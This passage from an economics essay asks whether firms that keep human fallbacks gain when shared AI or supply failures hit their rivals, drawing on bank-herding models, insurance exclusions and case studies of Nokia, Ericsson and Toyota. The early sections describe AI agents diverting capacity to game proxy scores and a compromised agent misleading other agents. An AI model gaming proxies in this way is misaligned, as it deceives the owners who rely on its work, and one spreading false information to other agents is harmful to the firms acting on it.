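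In Pinter's example, where a common loss would destroy 99 per cent of income, agents might divert about 3, 35 or 87 per cent of capacity. The formula gives a 14 per cent chance of the loss at 3 per cent diversion and a 99 per cent chance at 87 per cent. The technology and the agents' goals are the same in all three cases. Agents divert a lot when they expect others to, because they then expect little of the profit to survive.

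One firm's caution barely changes p. Suppose there are 100 equal firms and p is 5 per cent. If one firm stops all diversion, p falls to 4.95 per cent. If the common loss would take half of everyone's income, the firm's expected income rises by about 0.02 per cent. Its 99 rivals gain the same amount without paying for any supervision, so the firm gains no advantage over them. The model has an unlimited number of firms, so even this small effect disappears.

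In Pinter's model, owners can also pay for verification, such as hidden tests that make the proxy score harder to earn. When all firms verify more, they produce more and compete for workers, which raises wages. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which undoes part of the reduction in diversion that verification achieves. People are better off if all firms move a little spending from AI capacity to verification, but a firm that does so alone gains almost nothing.

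Diversion can rise or fall when one controller, such as a large AI provider, directs the agents of more firms. If the controller values those firms' profits, it has a stronger reason for restraint because diversion endangers all of them, but it also benefits when diversion lowers the wages they pay.

A common loss can also reduce later risk without favouring any firm. In an extension where households save to build AI capacity, a 20 per cent loss of income leaves 20 per cent less capacity in the next period. Useful computing becomes scarcer and more valuable, agents divert less, and the chance of another loss falls from 4.88 to 2.97 per cent. That chance rises again as saving rebuilds capacity.

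Pinter's model can't show that caution goes unrewarded in a shared failure, because it assumes that everyone loses the same fraction. It also assumes that no firm can produce anything without AI, so staff can't take over by hand. The model does explain why p may stay high even if every owner would like it to be lower, but how high is uncertain. Pinter asked AI models for parameter values, and their central answers imply a chance of 0.1 to 1.3 per cent a year, with a loss of 10 to 20 per cent of income. Two of the 36 scenarios they supplied imply chances of about 68 and 83 per cent.

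### Markets that share a mistake

Financial markets can pass on a loss to firms that never traded with the one that made the error. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model investors who estimate what an asset is worth. Human investors make independent errors, while AI systems share part of their error. If the shared error makes their estimates too low, the AI systems all sell and the price drops. The lower price can harm the business behind the asset, for instance by making it harder for the business to borrow. The price also enters the data the AI systems retrain on, so their next estimates may be even lower.

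If each round of this loop adds a fraction r of the previous round's loss, the total is

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

times the first loss. With r = 0.25, a loss of 100 grows to 133. Meng and Chen estimate that r lies between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes extreme losses 18 to 54 per cent larger. Without feedback from prices, r is zero. Shared errors then make prices more volatile but do not amplify losses.

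The estimate uses American institutions' reported holdings from 2013 to 2024, but it is rough. Meng and Chen infer the spread of AI partly from how similar those holdings became, and other causes, such as index investing, could explain that similarity. They acknowledge that they have not shown that the feedback is causal. In their formula, r is larger when an order moves the price less, which is questionable in a model of market crashes.

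An investor that relies on human judgement still loses money in a crash if it owns the same asset as everyone else and has to sell. If it has cash and patient clients, it can wait or buy more at the low price, and may come out ahead. Whether a cautious investor gains or loses can therefore depend on how much it has borrowed.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) studies AI agents that take financial actions themselves. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year. If they fail independently, about ten fail in a typical year. If half of each agent's risk comes from a fault in a model they all share, all 1,000 fail in one year out of 200, on average. Using 10,000 agents instead would not make this less likely. Nagaraj and Lee prove that shared faults set a minimum level of extreme losses that adding agents can't reduce.

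Agents with different models can still pass failures to one another. If each failing agent brings down 0.8 others on average, one failure leads to about five in total, but if each brings down more than one, a single failure can spread through much of the system. Cutting technical links between agents can keep that average below one, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that a compromised agent may also persuade others to act on false information. In their model, firms also spend too little on preventing attacks, because part of the benefit goes to everyone connected to them. Their numbers illustrate how a failure could spread but don't measure how likely that is.

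### No market, or no survivors

As losses approach 100 per cent, cautious firms can still gain enormously in relative size. If delegating firms lose 99.9 per cent of their capital and cautious firms lose 99 per cent, each cautious firm becomes ten times as large relative to its delegating rivals as it was before. But a firm left with 1 per cent of its capital may be unable to pay for a building, a licence or a month's wages, and its relative gain is worthless if it closes.

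If both types lose everything, the long-run growth rate is minus infinity for both. The formula for the change in market share then divides zero by zero, because no capital is left. The mathematics therefore gives no basis for ranking one practice above the other.

A market can also stop working while some of its firms survive. A cautious firm might still have its staff and machines after a failure that leaves nobody able to pay, enforce a contract or deliver goods. Its fallback may be very valuable to the people who depend on it, but the firm can't use that value to grow. Pinter's model excludes this case by assuming that some income always remains.

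Firms also can't learn from a failure that no firm in their industry survives. An industry that still exists can't have such a failure in its records, however likely one is. A fallback that protects only against that failure will therefore seem to cost money and bring no benefit in all the available data, and competition will tend to push firms to drop it.

Selection could still act if the failure did not reach another country, whose firms then moved into the empty market. It would favour whatever had protected that country, which could just as easily be a trade barrier or an old computer system as human oversight.

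## Does it pay a firm to fail together with its rivals?

In most of the examples so far, firms dropped their fallbacks to save money. But if governments, insurers or boards go easier on a firm when its rivals have failed too, the firm may prefer to share their risks even when avoiding them costs nothing. Economists have studied this mainly in banking, where two well-known models give opposite answers.

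### Too many to fail

Acharya and Yorulmazer (2007), in *Cash-in-the-market pricing and optimal resolution of bank failures*, model banks that each lend either to a common industry, which all of them can reach, or to an industry of their own. All the industries are equally risky, so this choice doesn't change a bank's own chance of failing. It changes only whether the banks fail together. (*Too Many to Fail*, by the same economists and from the same year, is a version with two banks.)

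When a bank fails, the government repays its depositors and auctions the bank. Surviving banks can bid only with the profits they have just earned. Outside investors can bid too, but they are worse at running banks, so a failed bank is worth less to them.

Suppose there are ten banks, and a failed bank is worth 100 to a surviving bank and 70 to outsiders. Each survivor has 50 in cash, and the outsiders have 200 in total. The table is calculated from the paper's formulas.

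| Banks that fail | Price of a failed bank, no rescues | Each survivor's gain, no rescues | Share of failed banks rescued, if rescue is cheap | Each survivor's gain, with rescues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| 4 | 75 | 17 | 0% | 17 |
| 5 | 70 | 21 | 29% | 21 |
| 7 | 50 | 50 | 69% | 21 |
| 9 | 28 | 130 | 92% | 21 |
| 10 | 20 | no survivors | 100% | no survivors |

When three banks fail, the seven survivors have 350 between them and bid the price up to full value, so they gain nothing. When nine fail, the last survivor and the outsiders have only 250 to spend on nine banks, and the price drops to 28. The survivor can then buy assets worth 180 with its 50. (In the model, bidders can buy part of a bank.)

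At such low prices, however, many banks go to outsiders who run them badly. The government can prevent this by letting some owners of failed banks keep running them. Each further failure adds a bank to the auction and removes a bidder, so the share of failed banks that the government rescues rises quickly. Rescues also stop the price from falling below 70, which limits a survivor's gain to 21.

Now suppose each bank has a 30 per cent chance of failing, and the owners of a rescued bank keep all of it. If the banks lend to separate industries, the chance of buying failed rivals or being rescued adds about 6.7 to a bank's expected value. If they all lend to the common industry, the chance of rescue adds 30, so they choose the common industry. Without rescues, they would choose separate industries, which would add 3.6, while the common industry would add nothing.

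The government could discourage herding by taking a share of every bank it rescues, but in this example it would have to take at least 87 per cent. Acharya and Yorulmazer point out that owners left with a small stake may run the bank for their private benefit, so the government can't always take that much. It could also promise not to rescue banks, but once most of them have failed, it does better to break that promise, and the banks know this in advance.

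The paper proposes giving the money to surviving banks instead, so that they can buy the failed ones. This costs the government the same. If seven of the ten banks fail, each survivor gains about 183 instead of 21, and the share that the government must take to prevent herding falls to 78 per cent. The policy doesn't help if all ten banks fail, because there are no survivors to receive the money.

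### Last bank standing

*Last Bank Standing* (Perotti and Suarez, working paper 2001, journal article 2002) models a different reward for surviving. Banks are tempted by speculative loans, which bring in more now but could ruin them. A bank that fails loses its charter value, the profits it could have earned in future. If the government lets solvent banks take over failed ones, the survivors face less competition and earn more. This reward comes from market power, so a survivor can gain even if it pays full price for its rival.

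In a simple example with two banks, a bank's future is worth 100 if its rival survives and 250 if it has the market to itself. Speculation adds 23 to a bank's profit on average but brings a 20 per cent chance of failure. The government does not rescue banks that fail.

| | Bank's expected value if it lends carefully | Bank's expected value if it speculates |
|---|---|---|
| Rival lends carefully | 100 | 103 |
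| Rival speculates on a different risk | 130 | 127 |
| Rival speculates on the same risk | 130 | 103 |

A bank earns more by doing the opposite of its rival, speculating when the rival is cautious and being cautious when the rival speculates. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. Caution has its largest advantage, 27, when the alternative is to take the same risk as the rival, because a bank that shares its rival's risk always fails when surviving would be most profitable.

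The reward depends on the survivor keeping its extra market power for a while. If a new bank replaced the failed one at once, the survivor's future would be worth only 100, and speculation would pay in all three rows. Perotti and Suarez find that an already concentrated market does not discourage speculation and may encourage it. A temporary increase in concentration after a failure does discourage it, but leaves customers with fewer banks to choose from. The government can limit this harm by letting new banks in later.

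### What decides between the two results?

Both rewards fit into one comparison. Let q be each bank's chance of failing and V the value of its future to its owners. If only one of two banks fails, the survivor gains an extra G. If both fail, the owners of each keep a share s of V on average, which depends on the chance of rescue and on how much the government takes in return. A bank's expected value is then

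same risk: (1 − q)V + qsV

separate risks: (1 − q)V + q(1 − q)G + q²sV.

The first exceeds the second by q(1 − q)(sV − G), so sharing a risk pays only if sV is greater than G. The chance of failure affects the size of this difference but not which choice is better.

If outsiders will pay 70 for a bank worth 100, G is at most 30. Banks then gain from failing together if their owners expect to keep more than 30 per cent after a joint failure. If surviving alone raises a bank's value from 100 to 250, G is 150, which is more than even a certain and complete rescue is worth. The two theories therefore differ mainly in the assumed size of a survivor's gain.

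That gain depends partly on how much money survivors have. A survivor with no cash or credit can't buy a failed rival or hire enough people to serve that rival's customers. But if many survivors have plenty of cash, they bid up the price of failed rivals until they are no longer a bargain. A government can also remove part of the gain by blocking takeovers under competition law, although customers may still move to the survivor on their own.

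A cautious firm might be an unusually good buyer of its rivals' assets after an AI failure. Suppose the rivals that delegated their work to the AI still have customers, buildings and machines but cannot run their businesses without it. Those assets would be worth much more to a firm whose staff know how to do the work than to an outside investor, who could not use them. The firm would still need enough staff to run what it bought.

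A rescue can weaken selection for caution even if it never changes what firms choose. In the earlier example, with a 5 per cent yearly chance of a shared failure, cautious firms win in the long run only if delegating firms lose more than about 31 per cent of their capital in a failure. If delegating firms would lose 60 per cent but the government replaces half of the loss, they lose only 30 per cent and caution no longer wins. If the government instead replaces the full loss after some failures and nothing after others, caution wins only if the government steps in after fewer than about 60 per cent of failures.

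### Do governments go easier on banks that are weak together?

In *Too Many to Fail?*, Brown and Dinç followed the ten largest banks in each of 21 emerging markets from 1994 to 2000. Of the 164 private banks, governments took over or closed 40, and other institutions acquired 32. Brown and Dinç mainly tested whether a government's decision to act against a bank depended on the capital ratio (shareholders' equity divided by total assets) of the country's other banks.

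Governments were slower to take over or close a bank when other banks were weak. The rate at which they did so rose by about 15 to 40 per cent as the other banks' health rose from the 25th to the 75th percentile. For example, if a troubled bank had a 10 per cent chance of takeover or closure in a year when other banks were weak, it would have roughly an 11.5 to 14 per cent chance in a year when other banks were healthy. The result held after Brown and Dinç allowed for the bank's own capital, income and size, the state of the economy, banking crises and the timing of elections.

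The effect was stronger for weak banks and in countries with large budget deficits, which suggests that some governments delayed because they could not easily afford to clean up failing banks. Brown and Dinç found no evidence that governments were protecting other banks that had lent to the failing one.

Acharya and Yorulmazer cite a study by Kasa and Spiegel with a similar result for the United States. From 1992 to 1997, regulators tended to close banks that had fallen far enough behind the industry average, rather than those that fell below a fixed standard. When the whole industry did badly, a bank could therefore get into worse shape before regulators closed it.

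These findings support the idea that failing alongside its rivals gives a firm more time, but a delay of this size falls far short of a guaranteed rescue. Brown and Dinç had no reliable data on smaller forms of help, such as emergency loans, so total support could have been larger. The findings also do not show whether banks took similar risks because they expected this treatment.

In 34 of the 40 cases, the government took over the bank and kept it running. Even if the old owners lost everything, a healthy competitor would not automatically have gained the bank's customers. The owners of a failed firm can therefore lose their investment in a rescue without its surviving rivals being rewarded.

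### Many small firms with one large risk

Chari and Phelan (2014), in *Too Correlated to Fail*, argue that keeping banks small does not prevent bailouts if the small banks all make the same investments. A hundred small banks that each hold a hundredth of a large bank's portfolio would together lose as much as the large bank, and the government would be just as tempted to bail them out.

In their example, banks can buy mortgages in New York or Florida. Each state has a 5 per cent chance of a housing collapse, and the two never collapse together. A mortgage pays $1.50 per dollar lent unless the borrower defaults. Ten per cent of borrowers default in normal times and 30 per cent in a collapse. If more than 25 per cent of all mortgages fail, the government pays off every failed mortgage.

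Suppose banks can lend in New York or Florida, and nearly all lend only in New York. If New York collapses, the government rescues everyone, including a bank that split its loans between the two states. If Florida collapses, there is no rescue. A bank that lent only in New York then gets $1.35 for each dollar it lent, while one that split its loans gets $1.20. So a bank does best to lend only in New York when the others do. Chari and Phelan point out that this outcome exists only because banks expect a bailout.

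But herding isn't inevitable. If all banks split their loans evenly, at most 20 per cent of mortgages fail, the government never steps in, and no bank gains by concentrating its loans in one state. The promise of rescue makes two bad outcomes possible alongside this good one, and the example doesn't show which of the three would occur. The example also assumes that banks gain nothing from outliving their competitors.

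Chari and Phelan want regulators to stress-test the whole banking system and check whether each bank adds to or reduces the system's exposure. The same reasoning applies to AI. Splitting a large firm into ten would barely reduce the risk of a shared failure if all ten kept the same model and none had a fallback.

### The manager's excuse

Managers may have their own reasons to fail alongside their rivals. Keynes remarked in 1931 that a sound banker is one who is ruined "in a conventional and orthodox way along with his fellows", so that no one can really blame him, rather than one who foresees danger and avoids it.

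Economic theory gives boards a reason to accept this excuse. The economist Bengt Holmström argued around 1980 that a manager's pay should depend only on results that give information about what the manager did. A recession that hits every firm reveals little about any one manager, so a board should compare the firm's results with those of its rivals. The same applies to dismissal. If the firm and its industry both lost 40 per cent, the manager did no worse than anyone else.

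This reasoning works if the manager could not choose the firm's exposure to the common shock. Although no manager causes a recession, managers choose whether to use the same AI model as everyone else and whether to keep a fallback. A board that ignores all shared losses therefore ignores the results of those choices.

Comparing managers with their rivals rewards a cautious manager when the shared failure comes, but an impatient board may dismiss the manager before then. Suppose the board dismisses any manager whose firm trails its rivals for three years in a row, and a shared failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year. A cautious manager then has about an 86 per cent chance of being dismissed at the end of the third year, which is the chance that no shared failure happens in those three years.

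Boards do not fully excuse chief executives for shocks that hit a whole industry. Jenter and Kanaan (2015), in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, examined 3,365 changes of chief executive between 1993 and 2009. When an industry's performance fell from the 90th to the 10th percentile, boards were twice as likely to force out their chief executives. Failing along with everyone else is therefore a weaker excuse than Keynes suggested.

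This doesn't necessarily make managers more cautious. If boards dismiss more managers in a bad year for the industry, even a manager whose firm did comparatively well may be more likely to be dismissed than in a good year. Weak managers may also be easier to spot in bad years. To encourage fallbacks, a board would have to ask, before any failure, how much of the firm could keep working without its main AI system, and be willing to accept lower profits in return.

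### Who would pay for a shared AI failure?

Insurance can have the same effect as a rescue, since a delegating firm with enough cover can survive a failure just as well as a cautious firm can. Premiums based on each firm's own precautions would still reward having a fallback, but only if the insurer can tell which fallbacks work.

Yuan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure*, simulated 300 firms for 300 days, with a language model making the firms' decisions. With insurance available, 84 per cent of firms had adopted AI by the end, against 75 per cent without it, and average bankruptcies fell from 4.3 to 1.3. Insurance may therefore encourage firms to delegate to AI while making each failure less damaging. But each firm's losses came from tasks an AI agent carried out for it, so the simulation doesn't show whether insurers could pay after a single fault hit all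 300.

Insurers worry that AI failures will produce many claims at once. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies* cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said the industry could handle a single loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims. If each claim were for $1 million, 10,000 of them would cost $10 billion. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line, which could pass a whole run of faulty goods and lead to thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have little loss history to use in setting prices.

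Until recently, most business policies did not mention AI, so they covered many AI losses by default. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy forms, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Lyons, one of them removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI. *The coverage gap* reports that the insurer WR Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, for claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

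Insurers' retreat from AI cover is far from complete. In *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, Rosanes (2026) describes a split market in which most insurers' policies are still silent on AI. The law firm Fenwick warns in *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* that insurers are narrowing cover separately in each type of policy, so a firm with several policies may find that none fully covers an AI loss.

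Exclusions leave more of the loss with the firm that caused it, which should favour firms with working fallbacks. But an exclusion for any use of AI would remove cover from a cautious firm that checks its AI's output as well as from its less careful rivals, and the cautious firm would have to rely on having fewer claims. These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which pay for harm to other people. A firm's own lost sales during an outage come under different cover, if it has any.

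Suppliers may not pay for much of the loss either. *AI Insurance Problem*, a post on an investors' forum, claims that every major AI supplier limits its liability to 12 months of fees. This is weak evidence, and large customers may negotiate better terms. But if the claim is right, a firm that pays its supplier $200,000 a year and loses $20 million because of a fault in the model could recover at most 1 per cent of its loss from the supplier. Removing the limit might not help much in a shared failure, because a supplier that owed such sums to thousands of customers could go bankrupt.

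The users of AI can go bankrupt too, which limits how much of the loss they bear. Suppose a delegating firm causes damage worth three times its capital. It loses everything, and the people it harmed bear the other two thirds of the damage. A cautious firm whose fallback prevents half of the damage still owes one and a half times its capital, so it also loses everything, and the market doesn't reward it for the harm it prevented. To keep any of its capital, the firm would have to prevent more than two thirds of the damage.

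*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes a federal backstop, introduced in stages, for catastrophic and correlated AI losses. The backstop could keep insurance available, but if every firm paid the same for it, cautious firms would subsidise delegating ones. A discount for firms that had tested their fallbacks would reduce this subsidy.

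Most of the public argument about bailouts is about the companies that develop AI. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for its infrastructure spending, then said the company was not seeking one. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place. In 2026 the campaign group Revolving Door Project asked Democrats to reject the use of public funds under any circumstances, in *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*.

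Sacks's argument fits the failure of a single developer. In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, a government also lets a single bank fail, because the survivors can take over its business. If several developers failed at once, the others might not have enough computing capacity to serve all the failed firms' customers, which would make the promise harder to keep.

If the government kept a bankrupt AI provider running, it would also help the firms that depend on that provider, even if they received no public money themselves. They could carry on without a fallback. The government would have more reason to rescue a provider that thousands of firms used than a small one, so the prospect of a rescue gives firms a reason to choose the same provider as their rivals.

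## What happened to better-protected firms after past shared failures?

A better-protected firm can win customers while its rivals are in trouble and lose them once the rivals recover. Sales figures for several years can show whether the gain lasted. A shared failure can also change an industry without shifting market shares much, if it forces a weakened firm out of a line of business or leads firms to copy a rival that coped better.

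### The Philips fire

In early 2000 Nokia, the world's largest maker of mobile phones, and Ericsson, the third largest, both bought radio chips from a Philips plant in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Together they took 40 per cent of its output. *The spider's strategy* (Mukherjee, 2008) describes in detail what happened next. On the evening of 17 March, lightning hit a power line and a fire broke out on one production line. Staff put it out within ten minutes. The fire destroyed eight trays of silicon wafers, enough for several thousand phones, but smoke and water also contaminated millions of chips waiting for shipment.

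Philips called its customers on 20 March and said the disruption would last about a week. A planner at Nokia had already noticed some routine information from Philips was missing. Nokia's top buyer of components, Tapio Markki, had once worked for a chip company and knew the cleaning would take longer than a week. Nokia began checking on the five affected parts daily instead of weekly. *Nokia's Supply Chain Management* (Walker and Wilson, 2012) reports that the Ericsson technician who received the news did not tell his supervisors until early April.

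On 31 March Philips admitted that it needed more time. Mukherjee writes that the plant was shut for six weeks, while Ericsson's *The problem with mobile phones*, a company history, says smoke and soot stopped production for months. Nokia set up three teams. One pressed Philips, up to its chief executive, to rearrange production at other plants, including those in Eindhoven and Shanghai. Another redesigned some of the chips so other plants could make them. The third looked for other manufacturers, and two existing suppliers responded within five days. Walker and Wilson report that Nokia lost no phone production. The head of Ericsson's phone division got involved only in early April, when few options were left.

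Nokia was protected by a routine for noticing supply problems early and solving them, not by a stock of spare chips. It had built up this routine over five years and used it on several components every year. Mukherjee does not say what the routine cost. Checking a few parts every day is cheap, but redesigning a chip within weeks requires employing engineers who understand it.

Speed mattered because there was little spare capacity. Philips's chip plants were already full, as were those of component makers across the electronics industry. Any capacity Nokia secured was unavailable to Ericsson, so Nokia's success may have made Ericsson's shortage worse. If both had reacted equally fast, Nokia would probably have got less. This kind of protection loses value when every firm has it, and so does a plan to switch to another AI provider during an outage.

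### How much of Ericsson's decline did the fire cause?

Ericsson estimated that it made about 7 million fewer phones because of the missing parts. In October 2000 its president, Kurt Hellström, told CNNfn (2000) that the company could have sold 7 to 8 million more. The table shows market share estimates by the research firm Dataquest. The first two years come from Gartner Dataquest (2001) and the third from *Mobile Phones in First Sales Drop* (Haskin, 2002).

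| | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nokia | 26.9% | 30.6% | 35.0% |
| Motorola | 16.9% | 14.6% | 14.8% |
| Ericsson | 10.5% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Siemens | 6.2% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| Samsung | 4.6% | 5.0% | 7.1% |
| All phones sold | 284 million | 413 million | just under 400 million |

Nokia was already pulling ahead before the fire, though writers on management often say the fire decided the contest. Computerworld's *Global Mobile Phone Sales Grew 65 Percent in '99* (2000) reports that Nokia's shipments grew by nearly 98 per cent in 1999, which implies that its share rose from about 22 to 27 per cent, a larger gain than in the year of the fire. Ericsson lost more than four points of market share in 1999, half a point in 2000 and 3.3 points in 2001, so it lost less share in the year of the fire than in the year before or the year after.

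The fire still hurt Ericsson. With another 7 million phones, it would have had about 11.6 per cent of the market in 2000 instead of 10.0, recovering some of the share it lost in 1999. But Nokia gained 3.7 percentage points in 2000. Even if every customer who couldn't get an Ericsson phone had bought a Nokia, more than half of Nokia's gain would have had some other cause.

The chips lost in the fire account for only about a third of the gap between Ericsson's phone sales in 2000 and the 15 per cent market share it had been aiming for. In August 2000, the company said it would not reach that share that year, according to CNNfn's *Ericsson affirms forecast* (2000). It would have had to sell about 62 million phones, some 20 million more than Dataquest counted.

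The financial figures are consistent with this. RCR Wireless' *Ericsson infrastructure growth on track, handset sales fall short of goal* (2000) reports that component shortages cut Ericsson's profits by $166 million in the first half of the year, and that the company expected them to cost another $277 million to $388 million in the second, for a total of roughly $440 million to $550 million. The phone division lost 24 billion kronor in 2000, or about $2.7 billion at that summer's exchange rate. Half of this loss was restructuring, and the shortages would explain a third to two fifths of the rest.

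In its report for the year, Ericsson also blamed a weak range of entry-level phones, falling prices and 3.4 billion kronor of exchange-rate losses. In July, Hellström had conceded in CNNfn's *Ericsson investors hang up* (2000) that the company's products had not kept up with the switch from expensive phones to basic ones. In October the board asked for longer battery life and built-in aerials. But Hellström said the phone business had been recovering until the fire, and Ericsson blamed the supply failure for leaving factories underused and forcing it to restructure. The fire was therefore responsible for some of the restructuring costs too.

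In January 2001 Ericsson announced that it would outsource all its phone manufacturing, and later that year it moved its phone business into a joint venture with Sony. The fire probably hastened an exit that was already likely, since the phone business had lost four points of market share the previous year and was in poor shape to absorb any shock. Walker and Wilson call the production delay a fatal blow to Ericsson's independent phone making. The timing gives this some support, since Mukherjee says informal talks with Sony began in July 2000, at the height of the shortage. The rest of Ericsson carried on because its network equipment was very profitable.

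### How long did the lesson last?

After the fire, Ericsson copied the kind of preparation that had helped Nokia, and in some ways went beyond it. *The Development of Supply Chain Risk Management Over Time* (Norrman and Wieland, 2020) follows up an earlier study of Ericsson's precautions. By 2002 the company had a manager for supply chain risk, maps of its suppliers, and contingency plans. It then had few serious incidents for several years. Norrman and Wieland write that the culture of caution "slowly faded" between 2002 and 2007. Key people retired, departments went back to working separately, and staff hardly ever practised the plans.

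A firm that had effectively lost its phone business to a supply failure became less cautious within about seven years. If a shared failure has a 5 per cent chance of happening each year, there is about a 70 per cent chance of going seven years without one, so caution that depends on remembering the last disaster will usually have weakened before the next.

Ericsson strengthened its protections again after several smaller problems. The financial crisis caused component shortages, an Icelandic volcano stopped flights in 2010, and a software fault left Ericsson unable to find parts in one of its own warehouses. Norrman and Wieland found that such incidents often prompted improvements, even though they seldom reduced Ericsson's output. This suggests that frequent minor failures can help a firm maintain a fallback, because they give managers a reason to fund it and staff a chance to use it.

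When the 2011 earthquake struck Japan, Ericsson identified its critical suppliers in the area within two hours. It narrowed the search to 37 suppliers, which made about 4,200 of its components. One factory near the coast supplied 36 components, and Ericsson had a second source for 30 of them. It ordered six months' supply of critical parts from its alternative suppliers and redesigned some products. Deliveries stayed fairly close to plan, except in one week about ten weeks after the earthquake. Insurance covered part of the cost, and it paid more because Ericsson could prove it had taken precautions beforehand.

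Some of these precautions are expensive. Ericsson runs three manufacturing sites where one would be enough, and it uses two contract manufacturers although it has only enough work for one. Others cost very little. After 2011, Ericsson used measures such as second sources and larger buffers to sharply reduce its number of critical suppliers in two years without extra spending.

Norrman and Wieland did not compare Ericsson with its competitors, so their study can't show whether Ericsson gained market share in 2011. The study does show that the same company can be badly protected in one shared failure and well protected in the next.

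### Toyota's chip stocks

The same earthquake changed how Toyota managed its supply of parts. The company had become known for just-in-time production, which keeps stocks of parts as low as possible. Shirouzu reports in *How Toyota thrives when the chips are down* that the disaster threatened the supply of more than 1,200 parts and materials, and that Toyota's factories outside Japan took six months to return to normal. Toyota then listed 500 items that needed a more secure supply. It required its chip suppliers to hold two to six months' worth of stock, depending on how long a new order would take to arrive.

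Toyota paid for this indirectly. It demands price cuts from its suppliers every year, and it returned part of that money to those that held stocks. According to Fortune (2021), Toyota also protected itself with a database of its suppliers and their own suppliers, which cut the time to find the source of a problem from two weeks to 12 hours, and with a policy of buying important parts from more than one company.

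During the pandemic, demand for electronics left carmakers short of chips. By March 2021 Volkswagen, General Motors, Ford, Honda and Stellantis had all slowed or stopped some production, while Toyota had raised its output forecast. Barrett (2022), in *How Toyota's unorthodox supply-chain model helped it top General Motors*, reports that GM had cut production by 278,000 vehicles by May. Toyota's American plants ran at close to 90 per cent of capacity through June.

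In 2021 Toyota sold more vehicles in the United States than GM, which had led the market every year since 1931. The figures for 2020 and 2021 come from KSL's *Toyota dethrones GM as US sales leader*, and those for 2022 from Fox Business' *GM retakes top sales spot from Toyota with strong 2022 finish*.

| US sales | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 2.55 million | 2.22 million | 2.27 million |
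| Toyota | 2.11 million | 2.33 million | 2.11 million |
| Toyota sales for every 100 GM sales | 83 | 105 | 93 |

Toyota's market share rose from 14.6 to 15.6 per cent in 2021, based on the market totals in WardsAuto's *Toyota Defends U.S. Retail Sales Title in 2021*. GM's share fell by more than Toyota's rose, so other carmakers must also have gained some of GM's customers.

Toyota's advantage weakened as its stocks ran down. A stock that covers S months of normal production lasts

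S/(1 − f)

months if suppliers still deliver a fraction f of what the firm needs. Four months' worth of chips would last ten months if deliveries fell to 60 per cent of normal, but only five if they fell to 20 per cent. In August 2021 Toyota said it would make 40 per cent fewer vehicles in September than it had planned. Rappler (2021) notes that it was the last major carmaker to cut production because of the shortage. It made about 513,000 vehicles that month, down from 842,000 a year earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Toyota's global output plunges on Southeast Asia supply-chain issues* (2021).

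Toyota still did better than GM in the fourth quarter of 2021, when its American sales fell by 28 per cent and GM's fell by 43 per cent. But in 2022 GM's sales rose by 2.5 per cent and Toyota's fell by almost 10 per cent. Inquirer's *GM reclaims U.S. auto sales crown from Toyota* says the remaining supply problems hit Asian brands hardest, and quotes an economist who ranked Toyota's inventory among the tightest in the industry.

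Toyota lost the lead after a single year, but the bottom row of the table shows that it kept part of its gain. The ratio of its sales to GM's was 12 per cent higher in 2022 than in 2020. Toyota's own sales were no higher, so the improvement came entirely from GM's failure to recover fully. One year is too short to tell whether the improvement lasted.

Counting vehicles also exaggerates GM's loss, because GM gave priority to its most profitable models when chips were short. Fortune (2022) reports that sales of its large sport utility vehicles rose in an otherwise dismal quarter, while Toyota's strong year owed much to ordinary saloons such as the Corolla and Camry. A firm that loses its least profitable sales loses less capital than its drop in market share suggests, and its capital determines how fast it can grow afterwards.

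Even a brief gain on GM could have paid for Toyota's chip stocks. Suppose a $30,000 car contains $500 worth of chips, and keeping them in stock costs a tenth of their value each year. Holding four months' supply would then cost about $17 per car, or less than 0.1 per cent of the price. If the 12 per cent gain on GM had been permanent, Toyota could have given up about 1.1 per cent of growth in each of the ten years since the earthquake and still broken even.

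Besides its stocks of chips, Toyota had three decades of experience designing and making some of its own. Shirouzu's sources thought that its knowledge of the technology was a major reason it avoided the early shortages. A rival would have found this knowledge much harder to acquire than a few months of inventory.

Barrett reports that many rival carmakers, including GM, had begun to adopt Toyota's methods by January 2022, and GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, planned to deal directly with chip makers to secure supplies. If these changes last, Toyota will have less of an advantage in the next shortage, but the industry will be better protected. A protective practice can therefore spread after a shared failure even if the firm that started it gains no lasting benefit.

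### Capital and bank failures

Banks offer a better test than any pair of companies because there are thousands of them and they have been through several crises. Their main protection against losses is shareholders' capital. A bank with more capital can absorb larger losses before it fails, but its owners earn less in good years on each dollar they invest because the bank borrows less.

*How Does Capital Affect Bank Performance During Financial Crises?* (Berger and Bouwman, 2013) covers American banks over about 25 years. That period included two crises that began in the banking sector, in the early 1990s and in 2007, and three that began in financial markets, including the stock market crash of 1987. Small banks with more capital were more likely to survive and to gain market share at all times. For medium-sized and large banks, capital helped mainly during banking crises.

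So capital helped small banks even without a shared failure. The result for larger banks fits the theory better, because their caution was rewarded mostly when many banks were in trouble together. It also suggests that the prospect of government rescues did not cancel the reward for caution, although it is based on only two banking crises.

Selection also requires banks to keep the same habits from one crisis to the next. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) tested whether banks do this or become more careful after a bad experience. They looked at the crisis of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. The banks that did worst in 1998 tended to do badly again in the crisis that began in 2007, even if they had changed their chief executive in between.

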